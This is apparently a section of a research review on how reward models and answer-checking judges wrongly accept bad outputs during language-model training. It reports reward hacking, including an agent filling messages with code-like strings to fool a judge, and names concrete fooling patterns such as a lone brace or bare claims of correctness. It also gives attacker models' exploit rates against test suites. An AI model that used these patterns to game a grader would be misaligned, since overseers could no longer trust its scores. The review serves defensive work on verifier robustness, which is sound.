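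Skipping the reasoning is not enough to prevent these errors. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, the general-purpose judges had to output only yes or no, and three of them (Qwen2.5-72B and the Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters) accepted most of the contentless responses. General-Verifier, Omni-Judge and R1-Distill-Verifier were trained as checkers and still accepted between 8% and 19% on average. The checkers that accepted the fewest, xVerify and Multi-sub RM, have this training and also give a verdict directly. That combination is a plausible explanation for their results, but it is not established because their training data also differs from that of the other checkers.

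Qwen2.5-72B accepted 67% of the contentless responses in Zhao and colleagues' study but about 1% of the misleading responses in Huang and colleagues' study. The responses differed, but the difference in prompts probably mattered more. Zhao and colleagues included the question in the prompt, while Huang and colleagues left it out for models without checker training. When Zhao and colleagues also left it out, the model's average acceptance rate on MATH fell to 3%. Acceptance rates therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model, so a team that changes the prompt needs to measure the rate again.

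An average over a family of similar answers can also hide a serious weakness to one of them. When Huang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B answers consisting of a single symbol, drawn at random from several, it accepted 8.3% of them. Lyu and colleagues used the same problems and prompt but tested only "{", and the model accepted it for 69% of the problems. A model trained against this verifier would be rewarded for using whichever symbol worked best.

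### Three forms of hedging

A response hedges when it doesn't commit to a single answer. It can list alternatives ("3 or 5"), qualify its answer ("probably 5" or "5, if x is positive"), or assert that the answer is correct without stating one.

It is well documented that some checkers accept answers that merely assert their own correctness. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B accepted the assertion 78% of the time when it came with a supposed reason, such as an unspecified check or theorem, and 13% of the time when it was a bare word such as "Correct" or "True". General-Verifier's rates were 28% and 6%. Larger models were not consistently safer. Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-72B never accepted the version with a reason, but Qwen2.5-32B accepted it for 17% of the problems. Lyu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B accepted one particular wording of the assertion for 90% of the problems.

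There is much less evidence on the other two forms. The published prompts contain rules for handling ambiguous answers and lists of alternatives, but the studies that tested these checkers did not measure how often the checkers follow those rules.

If the reference answer is 5, a qualified answer might express doubt, as in "probably 5", or hold only for some values of x, as in "5, if x is positive". Under the general-purpose prompt that Zhao and colleagues used, the judge is supposed to compare only the final answers, which suggests accepting "probably 5". But the judge is also supposed to reject anything unclear or ambiguous, so two judges could follow the prompt faithfully and disagree. Before measuring false positives on such answers, a team would have to decide which qualifications make an answer wrong.

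With several alternatives, the grading rule largely determines the result. Suppose that the reference answer is 5:

| Rule | "3 or 5" | "5 or 3" | "3. No, that is wrong. The answer is 5." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept if any answer matches | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Compare only the last answer | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| Reject if there is more than one answer | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Compare the last answer only if it replaces the earlier ones | Reject | Reject | Accept |

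The first rule rewards guessing. If a model's three best guesses have a 40%, 30% and 10% chance of being right, giving only the best one succeeds 40% of the time and listing all three succeeds 80%. On a multiple-choice question, listing every option would always succeed. The second rule removes this advantage, but it can still accept "3 or 5", depending on the order of the two numbers. The third penalises a model for correcting its own mistake.

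xVerify's prompt uses the fourth rule. It tells the checker to consider whether later answers correct earlier ones, to compare the final answer with the reference, and to reject the response if the final answer is unclear. Lyu and colleagues reproduce this prompt but did not test its effect on lists of answers. For multiple-choice questions with more than one correct option, the general-purpose prompt by Zhao and colleagues requires all of the correct options and no others, so listing every option would fail.

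The program that extracts final answers can determine how responses with more than one answer are graded, even if nobody chose a rule for them. The one Lyu and colleagues used passes the checker only the contents of the last non-empty box, the usual LaTeX marking for a final answer. The checker therefore receives only the 5 if a response puts 3 in one box and 5 in the next, but it receives both numbers if the response puts "3 or 5" in a single box. Two teams using the same checker on the same responses could report different false-positive rates if they extract answers differently.

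### A judge overwhelmed by code

Similar failures occur outside mathematics. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which an AI agent does tasks on a simulated phone, such as updating contacts or sending messages. A verifier compares each action that changes something on the phone with a reference list of actions. Exact rules check which tool the agent used and any fixed details, such as which email it replied to. A language-model judge checks free text, such as messages.

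When this verifier provided the reward in training, the agent found a weakness in the tasks that involve searching for information. In these tasks, the only action to check is the final message to the user, so the verdict depends almost entirely on the judge. The agent learned to fill this message with increasingly complicated strings that looked like program code. In one example, the user asked which contact shared the most calendar events with them. The agent announced the result but wrote a long string of nested template commands where the name should have been, and the judge accepted it.

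Froger and colleagues gave the verifier another check, which assesses a message's style without regard to the task. They report that this stopped the exploit and prevented new ones in further training runs. They do not give acceptance rates from before or after the change, or say how often the style check rejects legitimate messages.

They did measure the benefit of combining rules with a judge. On 450 agent runs that people had labelled by hand, a language model given all the criteria at once had a precision of 53%, so nearly half of the runs it accepted were failures. The combined verifier, using the same language model, reached 99% precision and also accepted more of the successful runs (95% against 83%). The 450 runs came from models doing the benchmark normally, not from the agent that had learned to write code aimed at the judge, so the 99% doesn't measure resistance to that exploit.

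### Judges released in 2026

Most of the judges in these studies date from 2024 or 2025. Lyu and colleagues tested two newer ones, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Qwen3.8-27B, alongside older models. They used one fixed response from each of 14 families, the 13 from Huang and colleagues plus "Thought process:". The table shows each checker's results on two of these responses and its accuracy on ordinary answers, averaged over correct and wrong ones.

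| Checker | Accepts "{" | Accepts "Thought process:" | Accuracy on ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 13% | 37% | 93.3% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 63% | 61% | 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69% | 86% | 98.7% |
| xVerify-0.5B | at most 0.4% | at most 0.4% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (2026) | 84.7% | 3.2% | not reported |
| Qwen3.8-27B (2026) | 0% | 1.5% | not reported |

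Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rarely accepts any response on the list except the lone brace, which it accepts more often than any other checker in the table. Its average acceptance rate over the 14 responses is about 6%. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" for 1.5% of the 471 problems, "True" for 0.4%, and none of the other responses. Newer models can therefore resist these patterns, but a recent release date does not guarantee that a model will.

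Fourteen fixed responses are a small sample of what a model might try. Lyu and colleagues also chose judges that could run on the same graphics card as the training, and switched off extended reasoning for the two new judges. The rates therefore don't measure how often the largest models of 2026, or the same judges with reasoning switched on, would be misled.

### Repairs and the evidence for them

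There is strong evidence from fixed tests that training an answer checker on contentless examples teaches it to reject them. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 opening sentences from model-written solutions, all labelled wrong, to 160,000 judged responses. These sentences typically restate the task, and none was among the ten contentless responses used for testing. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the combined data accepted an average of 0.1% of the contentless responses, with a maximum of 2.9%. Its agreement with human verdicts on ordinary answers was as high as GPT-4o's.

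Most of this improvement came from the original data. Multi-sub RM, which has the same base model and training data but lacks the 20,000 additions, had already lowered the average from 12.6% to 1.1%. The additions helped most on NaturalReasoning, where they cut the average from 5.2% to 0.7%. Zhao and colleagues did not use the repaired checker as a reward, so their result does not show whether training a model with it as the reward would expose another weakness.

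Removing the question from the judge's prompt takes less compute, and Zhao and colleagues recommend it for mathematics. They did not report whether it makes the judge reject more correct answers. Its effect also seems to depend on the wording of the rest of the prompt. Without the question, Qwen2.5-7B accepted "Thought process:" for 12% of MATH problems in Zhao and colleagues' test and for 86% of problems in Lyu and colleagues' test, which used a different prompt and different problems.

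Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority of five verdicts lowered the average acceptance rate of Qwen2.5-72B from 67% to 51% but raised that of Qwen2.5-7B from 13% to 40%. Zhao and colleagues made both changes at once, so the separate effect of voting is unknown.

Extracting the answer first helps only if the system rejects responses with nothing to extract. The program that Lyu and colleagues used passes on the last 1,000 characters when it finds no box, so unboxed filler still reaches the judge. Rejecting every response without a box would have excluded few correct answers. Their hidden reference checker did this and disagreed with a hand audit on only 5 of 200 responses, all of them correct answers outside a box. Even when the system extracts something, the text may not be an answer. In the failed training runs by Huang and colleagues, the brace and the random characters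 reached the checker as extracted answers.

Their runs also show that putting rules before a model doesn't prevent the model's false positives if it can overrule the rules. A response with no content always fails the comparison with the reference, so it goes on to the model, which can accept it. This arrangement recovers correct answers in unusual formats, but it keeps all of the model's false positives on filler. In Gaia2, by contrast, a response must pass both the rules and the judge, which works because they check different things. Requiring a mathematics answer to pass both an exact comparison and a model would again reject 45° when the reference is π/4.

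A mathematics checker could instead use a rule to confirm that the response contains an answer of the right type, then have the judge model compare that answer with the reference. Blocking individual phrases is less promising. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million short texts for phrases similar to their openers and quickly found new ones, including one that GPT-4o accepted for half of the GSM8K problems. In two training runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that the model being trained had previously exploited, but it began exploiting another pattern only 10 or 20 steps later than it had exploited the first.

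Broader rules can separate the known patterns from real work. Lyu and colleagues' detectors flagged all 6,123 misleading responses in an adjusted version of Huang and colleagues' set and none of 12,500 reference solutions. The detectors mainly check whether a response lacks mathematics, and they treat any response with a non-empty box as a genuine attempt, so a model trained against them might learn to put its filler in a box. They would also miss a subtle error in a full solution.

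## Benchmarks built from solutions chosen to mislead the verifier

A random sample of a generator's output contains few of the errors that a verifier is likely to miss, so several research teams have built benchmarks from solutions they picked, edited or searched for because a verifier might misjudge them. The meaning of a verifier's error rate on such a benchmark depends on where the solutions came from.

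| Source of the test solutions | What they represent | What the error rate shows |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that existing verifiers wrongly accept or disagree about | Natural outputs that those particular verifiers found hard | How well a verifier handles other verifiers' difficult cases |
| Correct solutions edited to contain one flaw | Flaws that the editors thought of | Whether the verifier notices each type of flaw |
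| Outputs found by searching against the verifier | The worst outputs that one attacker found with a given effort | Whether a weakness exists, and roughly how hard it is to find |
| Accepted or top-scoring outputs of a real system | What that system submits | How often its submissions are wrong |

Only testing on a real system's outputs approximates the selected-output error rate. Error rates measured in other ways also depend on how the test set was built, so the same verifier can have very different rates on different benchmarks.

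### Outputs that verifiers disagree about

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents an ordinary and a hard benchmark for checkers that compare a response with a reference answer. A response counts as wrong if its final answer doesn't match the reference. For the ordinary set, the researchers collected responses by 22 models to questions from 41 sources, and at least two people labelled each response. The finished set has 2,000 responses, half of them correct.

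For VerifyBench-Hard, 18 open models wrote about 1.45 million responses, and five language models judged them. Yan and colleagues kept only responses on which the judges split three to two, and human annotators labelled a sample of these. Of the final 1,000 responses, 709 are wrong. The table gives the accuracy of some of the verifiers tested.

| Verifier | Helped choose the hard items | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
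|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | No | 95.9% | 87.9% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | No | 92.6% | 87.9% |
| math-verify | No | 67.0% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | No | 92.0% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 95.8% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Yes | 94.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Yes | 92.4% | 62.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | 83.3% | 54.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout | Yes | 90.0% | 48.5% |

On each item, two or three of the five judges used to choose the items gave the right verdict, so their accuracies had to average between 40% and 60%. The published figures average 60.6%, so a few verdicts must have changed when the judges ran again. The 40–60% limit doesn't apply to other verifiers. Qwen3-4B scores two points below the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B on the ordinary set and seven points above it on the hard one, but this doesn't show that Qwen3-4B judges difficult answers better.

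Suppose, as an extreme case, that two verifiers each accept 10% of wrong answers and their mistakes are independent. If a benchmark contains only wrong answers that the first verifier accepts, the first has a false-positive rate of 100% on it and the second has a rate of 10%, although they are equally good.

Accuracy also depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. math-verify, a widely used rule-based checker, scores 67% on the ordinary set and 76% on the hard one, but the hard set contains more wrong answers, so a checker that rejected everything would score 50% on the ordinary set and 71% on the hard one. If math-verify never accepted a wrong answer, its score on the ordinary set would mean that it accepts about 34% of correct answers, and the same rates would give it 81% on the hard set. Its actual score was lower, so the hard items were probably no easier for it.

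Accuracy also combines false positives with false negatives, but the error totals still put bounds on the false-positive rate. gpt-oss-120b made 121 errors on the hard set, so it accepted at most 121 of the 709 wrong answers, or 17%. Llama-4-Scout made 515 errors, of which at most 291 can be rejections of correct answers, so it accepted at least 224 of the wrong answers, or 32%.

In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) built a smaller benchmark, Principia VerifyBench, to choose a checker for answers such as matrices, sets and piecewise functions. They gathered 168 cases in which math-verify and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, disagreed about whether an answer was equivalent to the reference, and compared both verdicts with human labels. o3 was right in 94% of the cases, so math-verify was right in the other 6%.

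The 94% is o3's accuracy only on answers where the two checkers disagree. If they disagree on a share D of all answers, o3's overall accuracy is higher than math-verify's by (0.94 − 0.06) × D. With disagreement on 10% of answers, the difference is about 9 percentage points. The benchmark can't measure either checker's overall accuracy because it contains no answers that both misjudged. It may also reveal little about false positives. Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, so o3 may have been right in many of the 168 cases because it accepted a correct answer in an unusual format. The evidence was still good enough for choosing between these two checkers.

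Gupta and Joshi describe a similar collection of disputed answers from the developers of CompassVerifier, a family of models trained to check answers. Most of the disputed answers were wrong, as in VerifyBench-Hard, which suggests that judges accept answers too readily. However, the same result could occur if most answers in the original pool were wrong.

A benchmark should depend less on particular verifiers if it is built from difficult problems rather than from answers on which verifiers disagree. *Hard2Verify* (2025) uses leading models' solutions to recent open-ended mathematics problems. Human annotators spent more than 500 hours labelling the solutions step by step. Many open-source verifiers did worse at checking these solutions than larger proprietary models did.

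### Correct solutions with a planted flaw

Editing a correct solution lets a benchmark's makers choose what is wrong with it. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for most of RewardHackBench, which has 1,203 pairs of a sound response and a flawed one. For the 784 pairs on law, policy or compliance, two New York attorneys drafted or revised the questions and the sound responses. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each response to introduce one flaw while keeping its length and structure, and three law students reviewed the pairs under an attorney's supervision. Typical flaws are citing an authority that doesn't support the claim and omitting a required reasoning step or a necessary caveat. The other 419 pairs come from LLMBar, an existing general-purpose benchmark.

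Eight reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, scored the sound response higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of the 967 held-out test pairs. The largest model averaged 79.9%, lower than two of the smaller models. Results varied widely by type of flaw. The 3-billion-parameter GRM-Llama-3.2 scored the sound response higher in every pair from one subcategory of broken reasoning. When the flaw was a missing caveat, it did so in only 21% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

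These scores measure how often a model prefers the sound response in a pair, so a score of 84% does not mean a false-positive rate of 16%. If a reward model scores the sound response 0.95 and the flawed one 0.90, the benchmark counts a success, but threshold selection with a cut-off of 0.8 would accept both. The measurement is closer to top-score selection between two candidates that differ in a single flaw. In a real search, correct and wrong candidates usually differ in many other ways, which can make the choice easier or harder. An advantage of the close matching is that a preference for longer responses can't explain the failures, since the flawed responses are on average only 1% longer than the sound ones.

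In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested process reward models on edited mathematical solutions. They used GPT-4o to produce thousands of edited versions of solutions from ProcessBench, in which human annotators have marked the errors. They then compared each solution's score before and after the edit, using two 7-billion-parameter models, one from Skywork and one from Qwen.

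Edits that preserved the meaning, such as rephrasing a solution or adding redundant words, changed the great majority of scores by less than 0.1. Edits that changed the meaning had inconsistent effects:

| Edit | Skywork model | Qwen model |
|---|---|---|
| Pair the solution with an unrelated question | Score typically falls by about 0.8 | Score hardly changes |
| Insert false assumptions into the reasoning | Varied and generally weaker falls | Falls by nearly 1 for some solutions, hardly at all for many others |

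Each model would look robust on a benchmark that contained only the edits it handles well. Both models reacted sharply to at least some changes in meaning that left the text fluent, so Tiwari and colleagues' conclusion that such models mainly detect fluent, reasoning-like text seems too strong for these results. The Qwen model may also be insensitive to the question because its developers trained it to find the first wrong step, and a valid solution to a different question may not contain one.

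A flawed solution's score can also fall without changing the verdict, as when it drops from 0.95 to 0.75 and the passing threshold is 0.5. A solution that already scored close to zero has little room to fall, so an unchanged score is a failure only if the original score was high.

The same technique works on programs that grade numerical output. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, took the reference outputs for 40 scientific computing tasks and corrupted them in known ways, for example by adding noise or shuffling rows. Five of the 40 graders accepted a clearly wrong output. One gave full marks to a table whose main results were missing. Language models instructed to cheat had not succeeded on any of these five tasks. Systematic edits reveal tolerances that are too wide and fields that the grader never reads, which attackers can miss because they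 look for shortcuts.

However, an edited benchmark covers only the flaws its designers thought of, in proportions they chose. RewardHackBench has about as many pairs with a missing caveat as with an omitted reasoning step, and nothing suggests that a real generator makes the two mistakes equally often. The rate for each type of flaw is therefore more informative than the average.

### Outputs found by attacking the verifier

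In a search against the verifier, an attacker repeatedly tries to reach a target, usually full marks without a correct solution. One confirmed success proves that the weakness exists, but the success rate depends on the attacker and how long it tries.

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) audited 1,860 tasks in which an AI agent works through a command-line terminal, for instance to configure a server. They told three leading models, which could not see the verifier's code, to earn full marks without doing the task. A language-model judge, with some human checking, confirmed successes on 409 tasks (22%). In Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark of terminal tasks, 47 of 89 tasks were exploitable.

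Those counts are somewhat uncertain. Four months earlier, *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reported 323 exploitable tasks out of 1,968 (16%), and only 13 of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Both papers report 3,632 successful runs, so they probably describe the same runs but count tasks differently. The earlier paper merged tasks that appear in more than one collection, which may explain part of the difference.

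In the earlier paper, the judge classified 75% of the 4,848 runs that passed a verifier as exploits and the rest as legitimate solutions. The researchers manually checked the first 49 tasks with a confirmed exploit and found no mistakes. By the 3/n rule, up to about 6% of such tasks could still be false alarms.

Zeng and colleagues also tested three attackers on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, with three attempts per task. The table shows the share of single attempts that succeeded and the share of tasks on which at least one of the three attempts succeeded.

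| Attacker | Single attempts | Tasks, at least one success in three | Tasks, same but with the verifier's code visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23% | 37% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 69% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 87% | 100% |

The tasks and verifiers are the same throughout, so a paper could report any figure from 23% to 100% as the rate at which these verifiers can be fooled.

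Attacker effort also made a difference on SWE-bench Verified. Gupta and Joshi cite Rajan's audit, in which a known-incorrect patch passed the tests on 18.4% of the sampled tasks when the attacker had a single attempt and on 28.5% when it could make repeated attempts. Rajan has since corrected the higher figure to 22.4% (11 of 49 tasks), because on three of the 14 tasks originally counted, the only passing patches were the reference fix or equivalent to it.

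The revised audit gives better evidence of how much the rate depends on search. The corrected figure comes from Claude Sonnet 4. With the same instructions, attacks by the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 28, 29 and 28 of the 49 tasks in three runs, an average of 58%. They succeeded at least once on 35 tasks, or 71%. These attackers could see part of the reference fix. When Sonnet 5.5 could not see it, its average fell to 32%.

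It is hard to tell which passing patches are wrong. When Sonnet 5.5 could not see the reference fix, 28 of its 91 passing "exploits" turned out to match it. If a bug needs only a small fix, the simplest patch that passes the tests is often the right one. Rajan therefore ran each remaining patch alongside the reference on several inputs and counted it as an exploit only if their behaviour differed. Some patches counted this way could still be valid alternatives, and counting only differences on inputs that the bug report describes lowers Sonnet 5.5's average from 58% to 22%. The sample is also narrow, since all 49 tasks come from two of the benchmark's 12 software projects.

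Reward models also vary in how much a search can raise their scores. Tiwari and colleagues used an optimiser to find text that would raise a process reward model's score when added to flawed solutions to AIME problems. The average score rose from 0.24 to 0.95 for a Skywork model with 1.5 billion parameters, but only from 0.29 to 0.35 for its 7-billion-parameter version. For the Qwen model, it fell from 0.66 to 0.44. A failed search does not show that a verifier is accurate. The Qwen model already gave these flawed solutions a middling score before the search, though its scores aren't directly comparable with Skywork's.

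*Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, a 2025 paper on reward models for general-purpose responses, reports searches that found outputs that fooled three leading models, each with different weaknesses. The paper warns that using language-model judges to confirm these successes may seriously undercount them, because outputs that fool the reward model can also fool the judges.

### Accepted outputs of real systems

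A benchmark made from outputs that a real system submitted needs no assumptions about what an attacker might do. Wang and colleagues' annotators labelled 453 such outputs, all chosen by searches of width 256. Public programming leaderboards supply many more, because they publish patches that have passed a benchmark's tests.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified that had passed the benchmark's tests, and ran them against stronger tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches. If every rejection was correct, 19.8% of the accepted patches were false positives. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

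*Patch correctness in automated program repair*, a 2026 review, gives reasons for caution about the SWE-ABS count. Before the main evaluation, the SWE-ABS team inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 with new tests that depended on particular details of the reference patch and so could reject a valid alternative. The team revised or removed those tests, but the final count is accurate only if the remaining tests are fair. A manual study covered only 100 of the rejected patches.

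Rajan's audit of training data used a stricter definition of "wrong". SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model, was trained on solutions that passed their tasks' tests. Rajan compared 873 of these solutions with the reference fixes, and 19.4% gave a different result on a case described in the bug report. A language model judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes and the remaining differences to be harmless or unclear. Taking a second model's review into account gives a range of 6.4% to 10.5%. No person labelled any of the solutions. The 873 excluded solutions identical to the reference, so the share of wrong fixes among all accepted solutions would be slightly lower. Two other training sets gave 5.4% and 2.3%.

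The choice of labelling rule can matter far more than this range suggests. Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches from five of the highest-scoring models on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark released in 2026, and found that 542 (40%) behaved differently from the reference on a requirement stated in the task. Two models independently reviewed these differences and agreed that 47 patches were wrong. A stricter review of those 47 confirmed 12 as wrong, judged 20 harmless and left 15 undecided. The 12 confirmed errors are 0.9% of all the passing patches, which Rajan treats as a lower bound. Another audit, TestJack, generated tests for each task's requirements and rejected 43.5% of passing runs on the same benchmark. The two audits examined different runs, but 43.5% is close to Rajan's 40% before any review, so much of the gap between 0.9% and 43.5% may come from which differences each audit counts as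 errors.

### Whether hard items overstate the risk

The main objection to adversarial benchmarks is that they test a verifier on outputs it would seldom receive. A cheating patch from a model told to cheat does not show that a model trying to fix the bug would write one. Optimised text can be even less realistic. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which strings found by search pushed false-positive rates above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. With more realistic wording, the rates were 27.5% to 58% for judges based on Llama models and at most 23% for those based on Qwen and Gemma.

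The objection is right that the false-positive rate on a hard benchmark can be much higher than the rate on a generator's usual output. Suppose that 2% of a generator's wrong answers resemble the benchmark's items, and that the verifier accepts 40% of those and 1% of the others. The false-positive rate would be 40% on the benchmark but only about 1.8% across all of the generator's wrong answers.

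The same example also supports the usual reply that search itself produces unusual outputs. Hard wrong answers make up only 2% of all wrong answers but 45% of those the verifier accepts. If they also tend to score highly, a search that picks the top-scoring answer from many candidates will submit them even more often. A benchmark of hard items may therefore represent a large share of the errors that get past the verifier, even though the generator rarely produces such items.

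DeepSWE allows a comparison between attacks and ordinary use. When Rajan had Claude Sonnet 5.5 attack the benchmark, 9 of 112 tasks (8.0%) accepted a wrong patch. Among leaderboard submissions, 8 of 103 tasks (7.8%) did, which is almost the same rate. Those eight tasks accepted 12 wrong patches, or 0.9% of the passing leaderboard patches, but this figure is not comparable with the attack's 8.0% because it counts patches rather than tasks.

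The 103 tasks also appear to exclude the nine on which the attack had succeeded, because Rajan had already written fixes for those. If so, ordinary runs exposed eight faulty tasks that the attack had missed. That would mean a brief attack can't be relied on to find every fault that ordinary runs will expose. It wouldn't show that ordinary runs are as good as an attack at finding faults, because the leaderboard models had many more attempts per task than the attacker.

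There is only modest evidence that exploitable tasks inflate ordinary scores. Sonnet 5.5 exploited 28 tasks in its first run. Across 134 systems submitted to SWE-bench, the average pass rate on those tasks was 28.6 percentage points higher than on other tasks of the same rated difficulty. Most of this gap can be explained by the 28 tasks being easier to solve. They were among just 32 tasks whose tests the attacker passed in any way, including with a correct fix, and tasks that one model can pass are usually easier for other models too. Systems did not pass the 28 tasks clearly more often than random sets of tasks that the attacker could pass (p = 0.09). The difference was clearer when Rajan combined three runs of the attack (p = 0.014).

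To estimate risk from an adversarial error rate, a team needs to know how often its own search would submit each type of item, which requires an audit of selected outputs. The audit can be more useful if the labellers learn from the benchmark which flaws the verifier tends to miss.

### How benchmarks age

Once a benchmark is public, developers can train verifiers on it, and the scores then improve faster than the verifiers do. Liu, Bo and colleagues tested this indirectly with a method that adjusts a reward model using a few examples from the three or four professional subcategories where it is weakest. On new pairs from those subcategories, the rate at which the eight models preferred the sound response rose by more than 20 percentage points. On the other subcategories, it rose by about 1 point on average. If RewardHackBench had contained only the subcategories used for the adjustment,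 the models would have seemed far more robust than they were.

New attacks on a repaired verifier show the same limitation. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers trained judges to reject strings found by an earlier search. A new search found other strings that these judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

Zeng and colleagues measured how quickly a fixed list of attacks goes out of date. They used a weaker model to repair the 102 Terminal-Bench verifiers automatically, and then had Claude Opus 5 attack them in three ways:

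| Attack by Claude Opus 5 | Success per attempt before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Guided by publicly documented exploits | 95% | 5% |
| Without guidance | 70% | 12% |
| With the verifier's code visible | 99% | 63% |

Before the repair, the documented exploits worked more often than unguided attacks. Afterwards they worked less than half as often, and a benchmark made only from them would have made the problem look nearly solved. The repairs were still real improvements, and they lowered the model's success rate on honest attempts by only about two percentage points.

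A benchmark can also retain many weaknesses after extensive manual repair. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes how an automated audit of a 731-task coding benchmark flagged 387 tasks for engineers to examine. According to Rajan, the engineers repaired or retired 480 tasks in 404 hours. When Rajan attacked a sample of 100 tasks from the revised version, 23 still accepted a wrong patch, and another 35 accepted a patch whose correctness remained unclear.

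Some repairs make a verifier worse. In Rajan's experiments, language models wrote new tests to block the exploits, and 62% of the tests with a clear result rejected the reference fix. In one run without a check for this, a language-model judge marked seven of eight exploitable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. A benchmark repaired this way could show fewer false positives simply because it rejects more correct work.

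Old items are still useful as a regression test for known faults. To find new faults, a team has to repeat the search against the current verifier. Results from different years are comparable only if the attacker, its number of attempts and the information it has stay the same. A stronger attacker will usually produce a higher false positive rate even if the verifier hasn't changed, so it helps to run the old attacker alongside the new one.

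## Whether errors found in advance are the ones that optimisation exploits

A weakness found in an audit may never matter in training. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, one verifier accepted many responses that contained no answer, but the model never exploited this, while a more accurate version of the same verifier failed within a few hundred steps. Whether training exploits an error depends on the model as well as the verifier.

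### Production times acceptance

A pattern earns reward only if the model produces it and the verifier accepts it. Lyu and colleagues combine the two rates into a quantity they call exposure, the number of rewarded responses to expect from a pattern in each training step:

exposure = responses per step × share of responses with the pattern × share of those that the verifier accepts.

Suppose each step uses 256 responses, as in their experiments. If the verifier accepts a pattern 90% of the time but the model produces it only once in 10,000 responses, the pattern is rewarded 0.023 times per step on average, or about once every 43 steps. If the verifier accepts another pattern only 10% of the time but 5% of responses contain it, that pattern is rewarded 1.28 times per step, more than 50 times as often. An audit that ranked the two by acceptance rate would wrongly put the first one higher.

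The same product determines what a search submits under threshold selection. If the verifier accepts 22% of all candidates, the rare pattern makes up 0.04% of the accepted ones and the common pattern 2.3%. Under top-score selection, the score also matters, because a rare pattern that scores higher than everything else is submitted whenever the search is wide enough to include it.

Training adds a further condition. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) rewards a response relative to the other responses to the same problem. If the verifier accepts a share q of all responses and a share f of those with the pattern, the pattern's average advantage is approximately

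(f − q) / √(q(1 − q)).

The verifier accepts the common pattern 10% of the time. On problems where it accepts 5% of all responses, the pattern has an average advantage of +0.23, so training makes it more frequent. Where it accepts 20%, the average advantage is −0.25, so training makes the pattern rarer even though it still earns 1.28 rewards per step. Such a pattern is therefore a danger mainly on problems the model seldom solves.

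Experiments with artificial errors fit this account. Egashira and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi summarise, trained a model on arithmetic with a checker that accepted any response containing a chosen trigger. When the trigger was the word "python", the model ended up solving 0.6% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", its first-attempt success rate levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because doing so gained it too little over answering normally.

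### Predicting the first exploit

Lyu and colleagues tested whether exposure, measured before training, predicts which weakness a model exploits first. They measured acceptance by how often the judges accepted their 14 fixed misleading responses. To measure production, they took 4,000 samples from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the model they were about to train, and counted how often each pattern appeared.

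The original model almost never produced any of the patterns. Even if a judge had accepted every instance, total exposure would have been below 0.03, and the model exploited nothing in 300 steps of training. The researchers therefore planted the patterns before the main training by fine-tuning the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they replaced with the misleading strings. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the shares rotated across three versions of the model so that every pattern was common in one version and rare in another. Comparing versions under the same judge shows the effect of how often the model produces each pattern, because the judge's acceptance rates stay the same.

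They then trained with GRPO for 300 steps, using only the judge's verdicts as the reward, while a hidden rule-based checker recorded which answers were correct. A pattern counted as exploited when its share of wrong but accepted outputs rose by at least five percentage points and stayed there for two evaluations in a row.

Of the 36 main runs, 12 ended in exploitation. The researchers also ran two smaller tests and recorded predictions before training. In four runs they blocked one pattern by rule, to simulate a repair. In six others they planted only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. The table shows how often each measure correctly identified the first pattern exploited.

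| Prediction based on | Main runs | One pattern blocked | Two patterns planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 3 of 4 | 6 of 6 |
| Acceptance rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 6 |
| Production rate alone | 2 of 12 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 6 |

In five of the 12 main runs, the pattern that the model exploited first had neither the highest acceptance rate nor the highest production rate. The two smaller tests make the single rates look worse than they would in ordinary use, because the researchers chose cases in which exposure and at least one of the single rates gave different answers. Acceptance alone also separates dangerous patterns from harmless ones better than the table suggests. In the 24 runs used for the main comparison, it ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 94% of the time, compared with 97% for exposure. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did so only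 38% of the time, which is worse than chance.

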